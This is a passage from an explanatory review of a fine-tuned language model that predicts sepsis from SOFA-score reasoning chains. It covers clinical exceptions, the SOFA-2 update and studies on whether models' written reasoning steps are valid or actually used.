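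A day is a long horizon for predicting sepsis onset. According to the review *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, models commonly predict onset 4 to 12 hours ahead and perform worse beyond 24 hours. Another review, *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, gives a usual range of 4 to 24 hours.

### Whether the warning comes in time

A correct prediction helps only if it arrives before doctors would have acted anyway. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) asked 153 clinicians at three US medical centres to read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis and say when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). An alert to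 start treatment at the predicted onset would therefore have come too late.

The survey covered only eight cases, and clinicians reading about sepsis in a questionnaire may suspect it sooner than they would on a busy ward. But delaying treatment can be dangerous. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, a study of 29,647 patients, found that those who received antibiotics promptly were less likely to die within 30 days, even after adjusting for symptoms and other characteristics. The study was observational, so it can't prove that earlier treatment prevented deaths.

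The Heidelberg model has a more basic problem than the seven hours. Its formula counts only patients for whom staff have already ordered antibiotics and blood cultures, so it can never correctly predict sepsis in a patient whom nobody has begun to treat for infection. Smith writes in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, a report on a University of Michigan study, that commercial alerts are likewise unlikely to change what clinicians do once they suspect sepsis. Including suspected infection in the input also makes the test easier, because the model can rule out sepsis in every patient without a suspected infection before it forecasts anything.

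Software that scores every hospital patient can warn earlier, but it also produces many false alarms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which 731 US hospitals use, on 227,091 hospital visits. With the alarm set to catch 60% of septic patients, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the hospital system. For septic patients it flagged before staff had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order.

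The Heidelberg model's alarms are correct about as often (25% of the time), but it detects only 26% of septic cases. The two results are not directly comparable because Wong and colleagues counted whole hospital visits and included emergency patients, while the Heidelberg test uses single days in intensive care.

The Heidelberg model could still help doctors decide which patients already on antibiotics to watch more closely or check again for the source of the infection. Those decisions depend on whose organs are likely to get worse, so the forecast of the failing organ may matter more than the word "sepsis". The kidney subscore would need to become more accurate first, because the text-only model gets it right in only 55% of chains.

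## Teaching exceptions and coping with a changed definition

A short program can apply SOFA and Sepsis-3 without error, but Staniek and colleagues argue for training a language model because doctors may want to correct a score for a chronic illness or its treatment. Someone whose kidneys failed years ago may pass almost no urine, whether or not an infection is making them worse. There is no agreed list of such corrections, and a calculator needs a written rule for each one. A model could in principle learn them from corrected examples.

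The researchers tested two sets of these departures from the definition, which they call exceptions. They took one set from the medical literature and invented the other.

### The 75-year-old with three exceptions

In the original chain, the 75-year-old man's SOFA total rises from 5 to 9 because his urine output falls to 150 ml. The revised version of the study reworks the example. His measurements stay the same, but he now has lymphoma and liver disease and is on dialysis. Both totals become 15:

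| Organ | First day, standard rule | Second day, standard rule | Both days, with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Circulation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lungs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clotting | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Liver | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kidneys | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **5** | **9** | **15** |

The split of points between clotting and liver is an inference. In another worked example in the study, a lymphoma patient gets 4 points for clotting. If dialysis also earns 4, the liver must account for the remaining 2.

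The rise is now 0, so the label changes from septic to not septic. This makes sense for the kidneys, because a drop in urine output means little in someone already on dialysis. The clotting exception is harder to defend, because the man receives the maximum subscore even though his platelet count is a healthy 310. If an infection cut the count to 30 the next day, his score would not change.

The wording of the chains is also a problem. In the study's other example, the clotting subscore is 4 "because" the platelet count is 49. The standard rule gives 3 points for that count, and the chain doesn't mention the lymphoma that accounts for the fourth. If the 75-year-old's chain follows the same template, it attributes 4 points to a platelet count of 310, which a doctor would take for a mistake. Adding "because the patient has lymphoma" to the template would fix this.

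### How well the model learned them

To mark these chains, the program has to apply the exceptions too, so the correct subscore depends on the patient's diagnoses and treatment as well as the measurements. The fine-tuned Llama's derivation correctness was between 0.945 and 1.000, depending on the step. The table compares its value correctness with that of two models that had only one-shot prompting:

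| With exceptions | Llama 8B, fine-tuned | Qwen3.6-27B, one-shot | Llama 70B, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clotting subscore, first day | 0.999 | 0.799 | 0.658 |
| Liver subscore, first day | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.843 |
| Kidney subscore, first day | 0.998 | 0.827 | 0.651 |
| SOFA total, first day | 0.979 | 0.407 | 0.145 |
| SOFA total, next day | 0.244 | 0.193 | 0.116 |
| Sepsis, F1 | 0.311 | 0.160 | 0.030 |

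The fine-tuned model gets the first-day total right exactly as often as it did without exceptions. Its F1 for sepsis is higher than the 0.254 it reached under the standard rule, but the two figures are not comparable because the exceptions change which patients count as septic.

The prompted models had almost no chance to learn the exceptions. Their prompt contains the standard SOFA table and one worked patient, but no list of exceptions. That patient has lymphoma and is on dialysis, but he passes no urine, which earns 4 kidney points under the standard rule anyway. The only sign of an exception is one extra point for clotting. The new patient to be scored has portal hypertension, a complication of liver disease, and nothing in the prompt indicates how many liver points that should earn. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether these models could apply exceptions, and a fair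 test would include the whole list in the prompt.

### Invented exceptions and unseen codes

The literature-based test uses the same conditions in training and testing. To find out whether the model could go beyond the cases it had seen, Staniek and colleagues invented a simpler set of exceptions using ICD-10, the international system of diagnosis codes. For each patient they drew a code at random, or no code, and added it to the question. The code affected the score of one organ. They kept one code per organ out of the training data:

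| Organ | Codes in the training data | Code only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | J40, J41, J42 | J44.9 |
| Kidneys | N18.9, N28 | N19 |
| Clotting | D68.4, D68.5 | D68.6 |
| Liver | K70.0, K70.41 | K70.3 |
| Heart | I50.0, I50.9 | I50.1 |

Derivation correctness for the SOFA total was 1.000 on both days, with and without unseen codes in the test data. In the test set with unseen codes, only 901 of about 3,000 patients have one, so the score mostly reflects familiar codes. But the codes changed the first-day total in 42% of that set, so a model that ignored every unseen code would have scored roughly 0.86. The fine-tuned model must have applied the right exception to nearly all 901 patients.

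The model may have needed only the first letter of each code to do so. Every lung code in the experiment starts with J, every kidney code with N, and the other three organs also have a letter each. A model that learned rules such as "K means liver" would score 1.000 without knowing what any code stands for. Testing the model on K50 would expose this shortcut, because K50 is Crohn's disease, which affects the bowel. So would Z99.2, which means dependence on dialysis but starts with a letter the model has never seen used for an organ. Llama may also know many of the codes from its original training, and the experiment can't show whether it used that knowledge or the shortcut.

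The test therefore covers new codes that have the same effect as familiar ones. Each familiar code appeared in about 1,250 of the 15,000 training examples, far more than a hospital's records would provide for most rare conditions. The test does not cover new kinds of exception, such as one that applies only when two illnesses occur together, records from another hospital, or a template that describes the diagnosis in words instead of a code.

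#### Two descriptions of the same exception

The two versions of the study describe the invented exceptions differently. According to the first version, an exception removes the affected organ's subscore from the total, while according to the revised version, it raises that subscore to its maximum. These rules have opposite effects on the total. A patient with no kidney points keeps the same total under the first rule and gains 4 points under the second.

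The first version's figures fit its own description. About 91% of patients in the main test set have a code, but the codes changed the total in only 40% to 43% of cases. Subscores are often already 0, and leaving those out changes nothing. Raising the subscore to 4 should change the total for most patients with a code, all except those who already had 4 points for that organ. Staniek and colleagues may have repeated the experiment with a new rule, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. Anyone reusing the data should check the program that generated it.

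The first version's rule also explains a chain discussed earlier, in which the second-day subscores add up to 9 but the score "increased by 0". The patient has the code N18.9, for chronic kidney disease, so his 4 kidney points do not count. His second total is therefore 5, the same as his first, and the chain is correct under that rule.

### Corrections from real doctors

In both experiments, a program applied the exceptions from a fixed list. A calculator with the same list would get every exception right, so the results don't yet show an advantage for the language model. But they show that fine-tuning can teach a model to depart from the published definition when an exception applies. A model needs this ability to learn doctors' corrections, though real corrections would be harder to learn in at least two ways.

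If half the doctors ignore the kidney subscore for dialysis patients and the other half set it to 4, the training chains contradict each other. The token-level loss then leads the model to split its probability between the two answers, so the one it writes may depend on chance. The developer would have to ask the doctors to settle on one answer, which a programmer could then write as a rule for a calculator.

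Marking would also become harder, because derivation correctness compares each step with the output of a rule, and the model would be learning from doctors because nobody has written that rule. A developer could hold back some of the corrected chains from training and check whether the model makes the same corrections as the doctors. That would measure agreement with those doctors, and a low score could mean that the model had learned badly or that the doctors were inconsistent.

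Staniek and colleagues leave learning exceptions from real clinical data to future work. A small trial would be enough to start that work. Three intensive care doctors could independently correct the same 200 chains, which would show how often they agree before anyone spends money on training.

### SOFA-2 and its new thresholds

A new edition of a definition can change the score for every patient, not only for those covered by an exception. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first update to SOFA in almost 30 years. It appeared on 29 October 2025, a few weeks before the first version of the Heidelberg study, which uses the original score. A panel of 60 experts proposed the changes, and the researchers tested them on 3.3 million intensive care admissions in nine countries.

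SOFA-2 keeps the six organs and the range from 0 to 24 but moves many of the thresholds:

| Measurement | Version | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung ratio (3 and 4 also require breathing support) | Original | below 400 | below 300 | below 200 | below 100 |
| | SOFA-2 | 300 or less | 225 or less | 150 or less | 75 or less |
| Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | Original | below 150 | below 100 | below 50 | below 20 |
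| | SOFA-2 | 150 or less | 100 or less | 80 or less | 50 or less |
| Bilirubin (mg/dl) | Original | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | above 12.0 |
| | SOFA-2 | above 1.2 | above 3.0 | above 6.0 | above 12.0 |
| Creatinine (mg/dl) | Original | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9 | above 5.0 |
| | SOFA-2 | above 1.2 | above 2.0 | above 3.5 | – |

The new thresholds raise some scores and lower others. A platelet count of 45 now scores 4 points instead of 3, while a bilirubin of 2.5 scores 1 instead of 2. A creatinine of exactly 5.0, which previously had no score, now has one.

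SOFA-2 changes the circulation subscore considerably. A norepinephrine dose up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute used to score 3 points. Now a dose up to 0.2 scores 2, unless the patient also receives another drug of this kind. The share of patients with exactly 2 points for circulation rose from 0.9% to 8.9%.

SOFA-2 reserves a kidney score of 4 for patients who receive dialysis or meet the criteria for it, including people on long-term dialysis, even on the days between sessions. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* points out that under the original score, the kidney points of long-term dialysis patients depended on local practice or the individual clinician. The standard rule now covers one of the Heidelberg study's exceptions, which weakens the argument that a calculator can't handle it. SOFA-2 has no equivalent rule for lymphoma or chronic liver disease.

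Ranzani and colleagues compared SOFA-2 with the original SOFA on first-day data from 289,000 American patients. The total score was the same for 49% of patients, lower under SOFA-2 for 40% (typically by 3 points) and higher for 11% (typically by 2). The two versions predict death in intensive care about equally well, with ranking scores of 0.81 for SOFA-2 and 0.80 for the original. The choice of version therefore affects which patients cross a fixed threshold, such as a rise of 2 points, much more than it affects how well the score predicts death.

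### The same patient under both versions

SOFA-2 measures urine output relative to body weight and time. The 75-year-old weighs 62.8 kg, so his second-day rate is:

150 ml / (62.8 kg × 24 h) = 0.10 ml per kg per hour

A rate below 0.3 for at least 24 hours scores 3 points, so his kidney subscore is 3 instead of 4. His other subscores stay the same under SOFA-2's ordinary thresholds. His total rises from 5 to 8 instead of 9, which still counts as sepsis. If he also had the potassium or acid levels that call for dialysis, his kidney subscore would be 4.

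His coma score could also change, because he may have received the minimum score for speech because of a breathing tube. If doctors can't assess his speech, under SOFA-2 they score only his best movement response, which is normal. His nervous system subscore would then be 0 on both days instead of 2, and his totals would be 3 and 6.

With a milder drop in urine output, the two scores lead to different labels. Suppose he passes 600 ml on the second day. The original score gives him no kidney points, because the amount is above 500 ml, and he is not septic. At a steady rate, that is 0.40 ml per kg per hour. SOFA-2 gives 2 points for a rate below 0.5 lasting 12 hours or more, so his total rises by 2 and he is septic.

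Conversely, a patient can meet the old definition but not the new one. An infected patient might score 1 point for low blood pressure on the first day and start a small dose of norepinephrine, 0.08 micrograms, on the second. The circulation subscore used to rise from 1 to 3, enough for a diagnosis of sepsis. Under SOFA-2 it rises only to 2, which is not enough unless another organ also gets worse.

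If the 75-year-old were on long-term dialysis and had no other exceptions, SOFA-2 would give him 4 kidney points and a total of 9 on both days, so he would not be septic. No doctor would have had to correct anything.

### Whether the definition of sepsis has changed too

SOFA-2 replaces the score used in Sepsis-3 but not the definition. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension*, which appeared after the update, still quotes the 2016 wording about life-threatening organ dysfunction. It also notes that the original validation covered general intensive care patients, not specifically those with sepsis.

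This leaves open whether a 2-point rise in SOFA-2 should define sepsis, as a 2-point rise in the original score does. The Sepsis-3 task force chose its threshold using the old score, and the same threshold on SOFA-2 selects a somewhat different group of patients. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, expect the change to affect sepsis research, trial eligibility and existing risk models. They recommend calculating both versions during a transition period so that researchers can match results under one to results under the other.

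### What has to be generated again

A developer who wants the Heidelberg model to use SOFA-2 has to replace the thresholds in the code and rerun it on every patient. This changes the subscores, the totals and some of the sepsis labels in the training chains. The marking program and the worked example in the one-shot prompt need the same changes. The development and test data also need new labels, and the septic cases need to be recounted, because the 7.3% in the current test set applies only to the old score.

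The template's sentence about the kidneys also has to change, because it currently gives one urine total for the day and the new rule needs a rate and the number of hours it lasted. The code can calculate both from the times in the record, and the chain already includes the patient's weight. The new sentence should show the division, because readers could not trace a mistake the model made in a step it didn't write out.

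The new score also needs information that the old code did not use, such as the type of breathing support. Staniek and colleagues had no data on the type of ventilation, although their list of 131 variables includes "Mechanically ventilated" and "Intubated", which would cover part of the rule. Drugs for delirium, which now earn 1 point, are harder to score because the list contains sedatives but not the usual antipsychotics.

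The age of the records also matters. SOFA-2 covers treatments that hospitals rarely or never used when the original score came out, and Ranzani and colleagues developed it on patients from 2014 to 2023. MIMIC-III ends in 2012, so it may contain very few patients on some of these treatments, such as high-flow nasal oxygen. The model won't learn a rule that never comes up in the records. The developer could use a newer database or add invented patients to cover the rare rules.

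SOFA-2 also doesn't prevent the false rises that missing tests cause. It recommends 0 points for a value missing on the first day, as the Heidelberg code does. After that, SOFA-2 carries the last measurement forward, whereas the Heidelberg code goes back only one day.

In the pipeline version, the separate forecasting model could stay unchanged because it predicts measurements and contains no SOFA thresholds. Only the language model that turns those measurements into scores would need retraining.

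### Whether old habits persist

The easiest update would be to leave the trained model alone and put the new SOFA table in its prompt. Nobody has tested this on the Heidelberg model, but a similar experiment suggests it might not work. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, then tested them with the same cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. The prompt stated the new values. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning did worse under the new rule than before their training, because they had learned to apply the old one.

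Staniek and colleagues cite this work to argue that generalising to new cases is not the bottleneck for their model. Their results support this claim for new patients under the same rule, but the card game tests a changed rule. The Heidelberg model is probably at least as vulnerable to such a change, because its training text never contained a table of thresholds and it was never trained to look one up.

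Retraining should be more reliable, and LoRA makes it easy because the developer can remove the old adapters and train new ones on SOFA-2 chains. Continuing from the old adapters might be faster, but the model would start out giving high probability to the old scores. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so even without adapters, its training data can cover only the original SOFA. The results with exceptions suggest that fine-tuning can override what the model learned from that data, because the model learned scores that contradict the published table.

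Average accuracy could hide cases where the model still applies the original thresholds. In the American data, a model that applied those thresholds perfectly would still get the SOFA-2 total right for about half of all patients, and most individual subscores would match. A better test would use only patients for whom the two versions give different scores, such as those with a platelet count between 50 and 80 or a bilirubin between 2 and 3. The developer could then count how often the model gives the old score.

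A hospital that follows the advice to calculate both versions could keep two sets of adapters and load whichever it needs. It could also train one model on both kinds of chain, with a sentence in the question naming the version to use. The experiment with invented codes suggests this could work, since a short code in the question changed how the model scored an organ. The two versions differ in all six organs, though, so the developer would need to check that the model doesn't mix their thresholds in one chain.

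## What models trained on checkable chains show about written reasoning

In the Heidelberg tests, the verdict almost always followed from the totals the model had written. But all the test patients came from the same database as the training examples, and a model may behave differently on unfamiliar cases (distribution shift). Experiments with school mathematics and mazes have tested this with the same basic method, training models on correct steps generated by a program and then giving them harder problems. The researchers also trained some models on chains they had deliberately corrupted.

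### School mathematics with a known solution

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems that Ye and colleagues built to study how language models learn to reason. The generator records which quantities each answer depends on, so it can write a correct chain for every problem, and a program can check a model's chain against the same record. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 is kept. For example, 21 + 18 is 39, which becomes 16.

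One problem states that each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine) and that a salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. A manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees, and each estuary has 2 walruses. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | given | 18 |
| Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + 18 | 21 |
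| Salivary glands per manatee | same as manatees per salt marsh | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39 | 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | 21 × 16 = 336 | 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant, so the correct chain leaves them out.

The program checks that each name is defined before a step uses it, that each step uses exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the chain ends with the quantity in the question. A chain containing 21 × 16 = 15 fails on arithmetic. A chain also fails if it calculates the organs per manatee by adding ilea to the number of manatees in the marsh instead of to the salivary glands. Both numbers are 21, so the answer is still 14, but the step makes no sense. The Heidelberg check compares only numbers, so it could not detect this kind of mistake.

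The models have 124 million weights, about one sixty-fifth as many as the Heidelberg Llama, and they started from random weights with no earlier training on text. Each trained on about 51 million problems that needed up to 15 operations. Puduppully and colleagues then tested the model trained on correct chains with 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty:

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Of these, with an invalid chain | Share |
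|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (hardest in training) | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

On familiar problems, a correct answer almost always comes with a valid chain. But on problems with 23 operations, nearly a third of correct answers come with an invalid chain, even though the training data contained no invalid chains and writing one offered no benefit.

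Of the 750 invalid chains, 384 (51%) pass every check on form and arithmetic, so a reader would find the mistake only by comparing the chain with the problem. The mistake is nearly always a step that uses the wrong quantity. In 234 chains, the answer was still correct because the wrong quantity, or the result of the step, happened to have the right value. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error.

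Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values and about 15% of the answers are 0, so the 31.6% figure partly reflects the benchmark's design. But the sepsis verdict has only two possible values, which makes it even easier for an error in the reasoning to leave the verdict unchanged.

The figure also depends on how good the model is. Ye and colleagues reported a correct answer with a valid chain for 76.8% of the 23-operation problems. Puduppully and colleagues later used the same training recipe and reached only 39.7%, and doubling the training time did not close the gap. If a model did as well as Ye and colleagues reported, at most 23% of its correct answers could have an invalid chain.

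A valid chain is still good evidence that the answer is right. At 23 operations, 94% of the valid chains led to the correct answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. However, a doctor who found that a model's alarms were usually right could not conclude from this that its chains were valid.

### Training on another problem's chain

Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on problems paired with the correct answer but a chain from an unrelated problem. In one test problem, a newt nook has 13 Gila monsters and 4 more skinks than Gila monsters, and the model has to find the number of animals. There are 17 skinks, so the total is 13 + 17 = 30, which becomes 7. The model wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth, all with the value 0, and then gave the correct answer, 7.

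The answer can't have come from the content of those steps. The network must have computed it internally from the problem while writing a chain in the form it had learned. This is direct evidence that a model can produce its answer and its chain by separate processes, a possibility the training loss doesn't rule out.

In another version, the researchers kept each problem's own chain but shuffled the words, numbers and symbols in its opening sentences. These are the percentages of correct answers:

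| Training chains | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No chain | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped chains averaged 82%, which was lower than the score of a model with no chain. Almost half of the problems in that average needed four operations or fewer, and the swapped-chain model solved nearly all of those. It got only 20% right at 15 operations, and on harder problems it did little better than a program that always answers 0. Irrelevant steps therefore did not help on this task, and long problems required relevant ones.

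Shuffling a tenth of the sentences, which scrambles about a fifth of the tokens, made almost no difference to accuracy. No chain from this model passes the checks, because each one opens with an unreadable jumble. The jumble still contains the names and values that later steps need. In one published example from the 30% version, the readable part of the chain takes the values 13 and 22 from the jumble, and both are correct. In another, the model picks out 5 instead of 19, which leads to a wrong answer. The written numbers seem to contribute to the answer in these cases, even though a person can't read them as an argument.

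Puduppully and colleagues caution that a model that writes an invalid chain may still have done useful reasoning internally. Their experiments do not measure whether a chain reflects the computation behind the answer.

A related test found that a model's short solutions came largely from its training text. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on chains that calculated every quantity, only 40% of its chains for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% after ordinary training. Ye and colleagues had interpreted their model's short solutions as a sign that it planned which quantities to calculate. The Heidelberg chains' orderly progress through six organs likewise comes from the template, so it isn't evidence that the model has planned anything.

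### Finding a path through a maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained models to find a path through a maze of 30 by 30 cells. The training chains record the operations of A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps remaining, which is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. From cell (1, 3) to a goal at (2, 5), the estimate is 1 + 2 = 3. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always explores the one with the lowest sum next.

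The chain contains a line for each cell that A* puts on the list and another for each cell it explores. A checking program replays these lines and rejects the chain if, for example, the search enters a wall or explores a cell that was never on the list. It also rejects a chain whose search leads to a different path from the model's answer.

The models had about 380 million weights and again started from scratch. One trained on 500,000 mazes without loops and another on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls. Valmeekam and colleagues trained both with correct chains, and then trained two more on the same mazes with the chains swapped. Afterwards they gave each model some reinforcement learning, with 16 attempts at each problem and a reward only for correct paths, whatever the chain contained. These are the results on the kind of maze each model had trained on:

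| Mazes and chains | Correct paths, before → after reinforcement learning | Valid chains among correct paths, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct chains | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped chains | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls, correct chains | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped chains | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

On the mazes, swapped chains worked at least as well as correct ones, the opposite of the result on harder mathematics problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this is because a harder mathematics problem requires more successive calculations, while a new type of maze only rearranges the walls of a grid of the same size.

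The reason swapped chains help at all is less clear. A model trained without chains on loop-free mazes found only 10.0% of the paths. Swapped chains may help because writing extra tokens gives the network more computation before it answers, whatever the tokens mean. Pfau and colleagues found in 2024 that meaningless filler tokens could replace written steps with little loss on a task whose parts can run in parallel.

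During reinforcement learning, chains stayed valid on loop-free mazes as accuracy improved. On mazes with random walls, accuracy rose by 33 percentage points, but the share of correct paths with valid chains fell by almost half. The share of all these mazes with both a correct path and a valid chain fell from about 46% to 39%. Rewarding only the final answer can therefore damage chains that supervised fine-tuning had made mostly valid.

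On harder mazes, as on harder arithmetic, correct answers were less likely to come with a valid chain. Valmeekam and colleagues trained another model on mazes whose A* chains were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes of that difficulty, it found 67.8% of the paths, and 87.9% of those came with a valid chain. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found 16.2% of the paths, and 51.8% of those came with a valid chain.

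### The same test on a pretrained model

All these models started from random weights, whereas the Heidelberg Llama had already trained on an enormous amount of text. A smaller experiment in the appendix of the maze study comes much closer to the clinical one. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion weights, using LoRA adapters and 50,000 loop-free mazes. They wrote the A* steps as English sentences. The table shows correct paths, with the share of those that had a valid chain in brackets:

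| Training text | Loop-free mazes as in training | Loop-free mazes with longer corridors | Caves with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Correct chains | 100.0% (100.0%) | 99.3% (100.0%) | 53.4% (33.7%) |
| Swapped chains | 98.0% (0%) | 76.6% (0%) | 38.1% (0%) |

These results favour correct chains considerably more than Valmeekam and colleagues suggest when they call them largely consistent with those from the small models. Correct chains gave better results than swapped ones on all five types of maze, and by 23 percentage points on mazes with longer corridors. The chains also stayed valid on those mazes, although the model had not trained on any like them.

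On caves, two thirds of the correct paths came with an invalid chain, and the model that wrote no chain found more paths. Pretraining therefore let the model go further from its training examples before distribution shift became a problem, but did not prevent it. The path-only model may also have been accurate because Qwen had already seen similar mazes, a possibility Valmeekam and colleagues mention.

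### Other evidence on whether the steps need to be correct

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 1 billion weights on solutions to school mathematics problems. They inserted realistic errors into a growing share of the solutions. The model solved 43.6% of the test problems in at least one of two attempts when none of the training solutions contained errors, and 13.8% when all of them did.

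This is evidence that correct examples matter when fine-tuning is the only training, but the fall in accuracy overstates the effect of wrong steps. The second figure averages three kinds of faulty example, two of which also had a wrong final answer. Examples with faulty steps and a correct answer did the least harm. Reinforcement learning then brought accuracy back to about 60%, whatever the quality of the earlier examples. It could do this because it rewarded correct answers, so the recovery does not show that the written steps were correct.

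*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues, 2025) compared training on correct chains with training on answers alone. Small models learned facts about invented entities and then had to combine them. Some questions required two lookups in a row about entities that the training questions had not covered. The model trained on chains answered all of these correctly, and the model trained on answers alone answered none. When asked to find the one entity that met two conditions, the model trained on chains wrote the right steps for 93% of new questions but gave the right answer to only 1%.

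Pengmei and colleagues also found a phase early in training when models gave correct answers but skipped or contradicted their own steps. The answers and steps came to agree later in training. A developer who tracks only answer accuracy could therefore stop training too soon. Checking whether the derivations are correct during training would reveal the mismatch.

Rewarding each step, as well as the result, may help too. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) compares two models that predict what a computer program will do. The model rewarded only for the result got 85.6% of final results and 63.5% of intermediate values right. The model with rewards for individual steps got 91.6% and 80.7% right, which narrowed the gap between final results and intermediate values from 22 percentage points to 11.

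Other results give weaker support for the idea that correct steps help. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, fine-tuned pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights to answer questions about short texts. Each chain had two steps, naming the type of question and finding the relevant fact. Correct chains led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems, and training on incorrect chains did not consistently lower accuracy. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes cases in which models learned more from chains written by language models, even with wrong final answers, than from correct chains written by people. The paper's suggested explanation is that models learn more easily from text similar to what they would write themselves.

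The mathematics, maze and question-answering studies are not fully independent, because Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University is an author of all three. His group also published a general argument, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026). They object to treating the text before an answer as thoughts that show the user how the model works, but not to research on how that text helps the model. They think researchers can test whether the text leads logically to the answer, and a program can check this for the Heidelberg chains.

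### How far the results apply to the sepsis model

Puduppully and colleagues warn against extending their results directly to the largest current models. The sepsis task also differs from theirs in two ways that should help. Its chain always has the same structure, so no patient can require more steps than the training examples contained. The template also puts each organ's measurements just before its subscore, so the model doesn't have to choose which quantities belong together. This should make the most common hidden fault in the mathematics chains less likely.

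The closest equivalent to a harder problem is probably a longer list of readings. If a hospital recorded blood pressure every five minutes, the model would have to find the lowest mean arterial pressure among 288 pairs of numbers without writing out its calculations. Accuracy on this step could fall while every later step remained correct. An unfamiliar drug or a different way of recording urine output could cause similar problems. Staniek and colleagues have tested their model only on MIMIC-III, and they name two other databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU, as a next step.

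The simplicity of the task also has a disadvantage, because a network can more easily do a short calculation without using what it writes. In the mathematics experiment, the model without chains solved 94% of the seven-operation problems and 49% of those with eleven. It has 12 layers, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32. Once the second day's subscores are in the text, the sepsis verdict needs only five additions, a subtraction, a comparison with 2 and a check for suspected infection. Llama could probably do all of this internally. The sepsis chain is therefore easier to get right than a long mathematics solution, but its correctness is weaker evidence that the model relied on it.

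Nobody has yet trained the Heidelberg model on swapped chains, where each patient gets another patient's chain up to the second SOFA total but keeps their own correct verdict. A model trained this way might well reach an F1 similar to that of the models that write chains, since the model trained only on the verdict predicts sepsis about as well as they do.

Every subscore and total would pass the derivation correctness check, as they do when a model copies a worked example from its prompt. The verdict would often pass too, because few patients are septic. If 7.3% of the patients are septic and 7.3% of the borrowed chains end in a verdict of sepsis, random pairings would agree about 86% of the time. Checking value correctness for the first day would expose the fault, because the platelet counts would be another patient's.

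## Testing whether a clinical model uses the steps it writes

In the first version of their study, Staniek and colleagues wrote that derivation correctness also measures faithfulness, because it checks whether the chain accurately represents the process behind a prediction. They withdrew this claim in the revised version, writing that the measure does not prove that the chain reflects the computation. The correction was necessary because derivation correctness compares parts of the text with each other, and a model can write a consistent text without using it. In the swapped-chain experiments with mathematics and mazes, models gave correct answers after chains that belonged to other problems.

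The revised appendix still describes HuatuoGPT-o1's output as "fluent but unfaithful reasoning", which confuses whether the reasoning is correct with whether the model used it to reach its verdict. HuatuoGPT-o1 wrote that a suspected infection overrides the two-point requirement and then predicted sepsis. That step breaks the rule, but it may well have led to the verdict, in which case the reasoning was wrong but faithful. The Heidelberg model's chains could be correct at every step and still have no effect on its verdict.

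### What forced decoding shows

Staniek and colleagues collected some evidence on this question in a test designed for another purpose. When they gave the fine-tuned model the correct chain up to an organ's last measurement, it wrote the right second-day subscore in at least 99.6% of windows.

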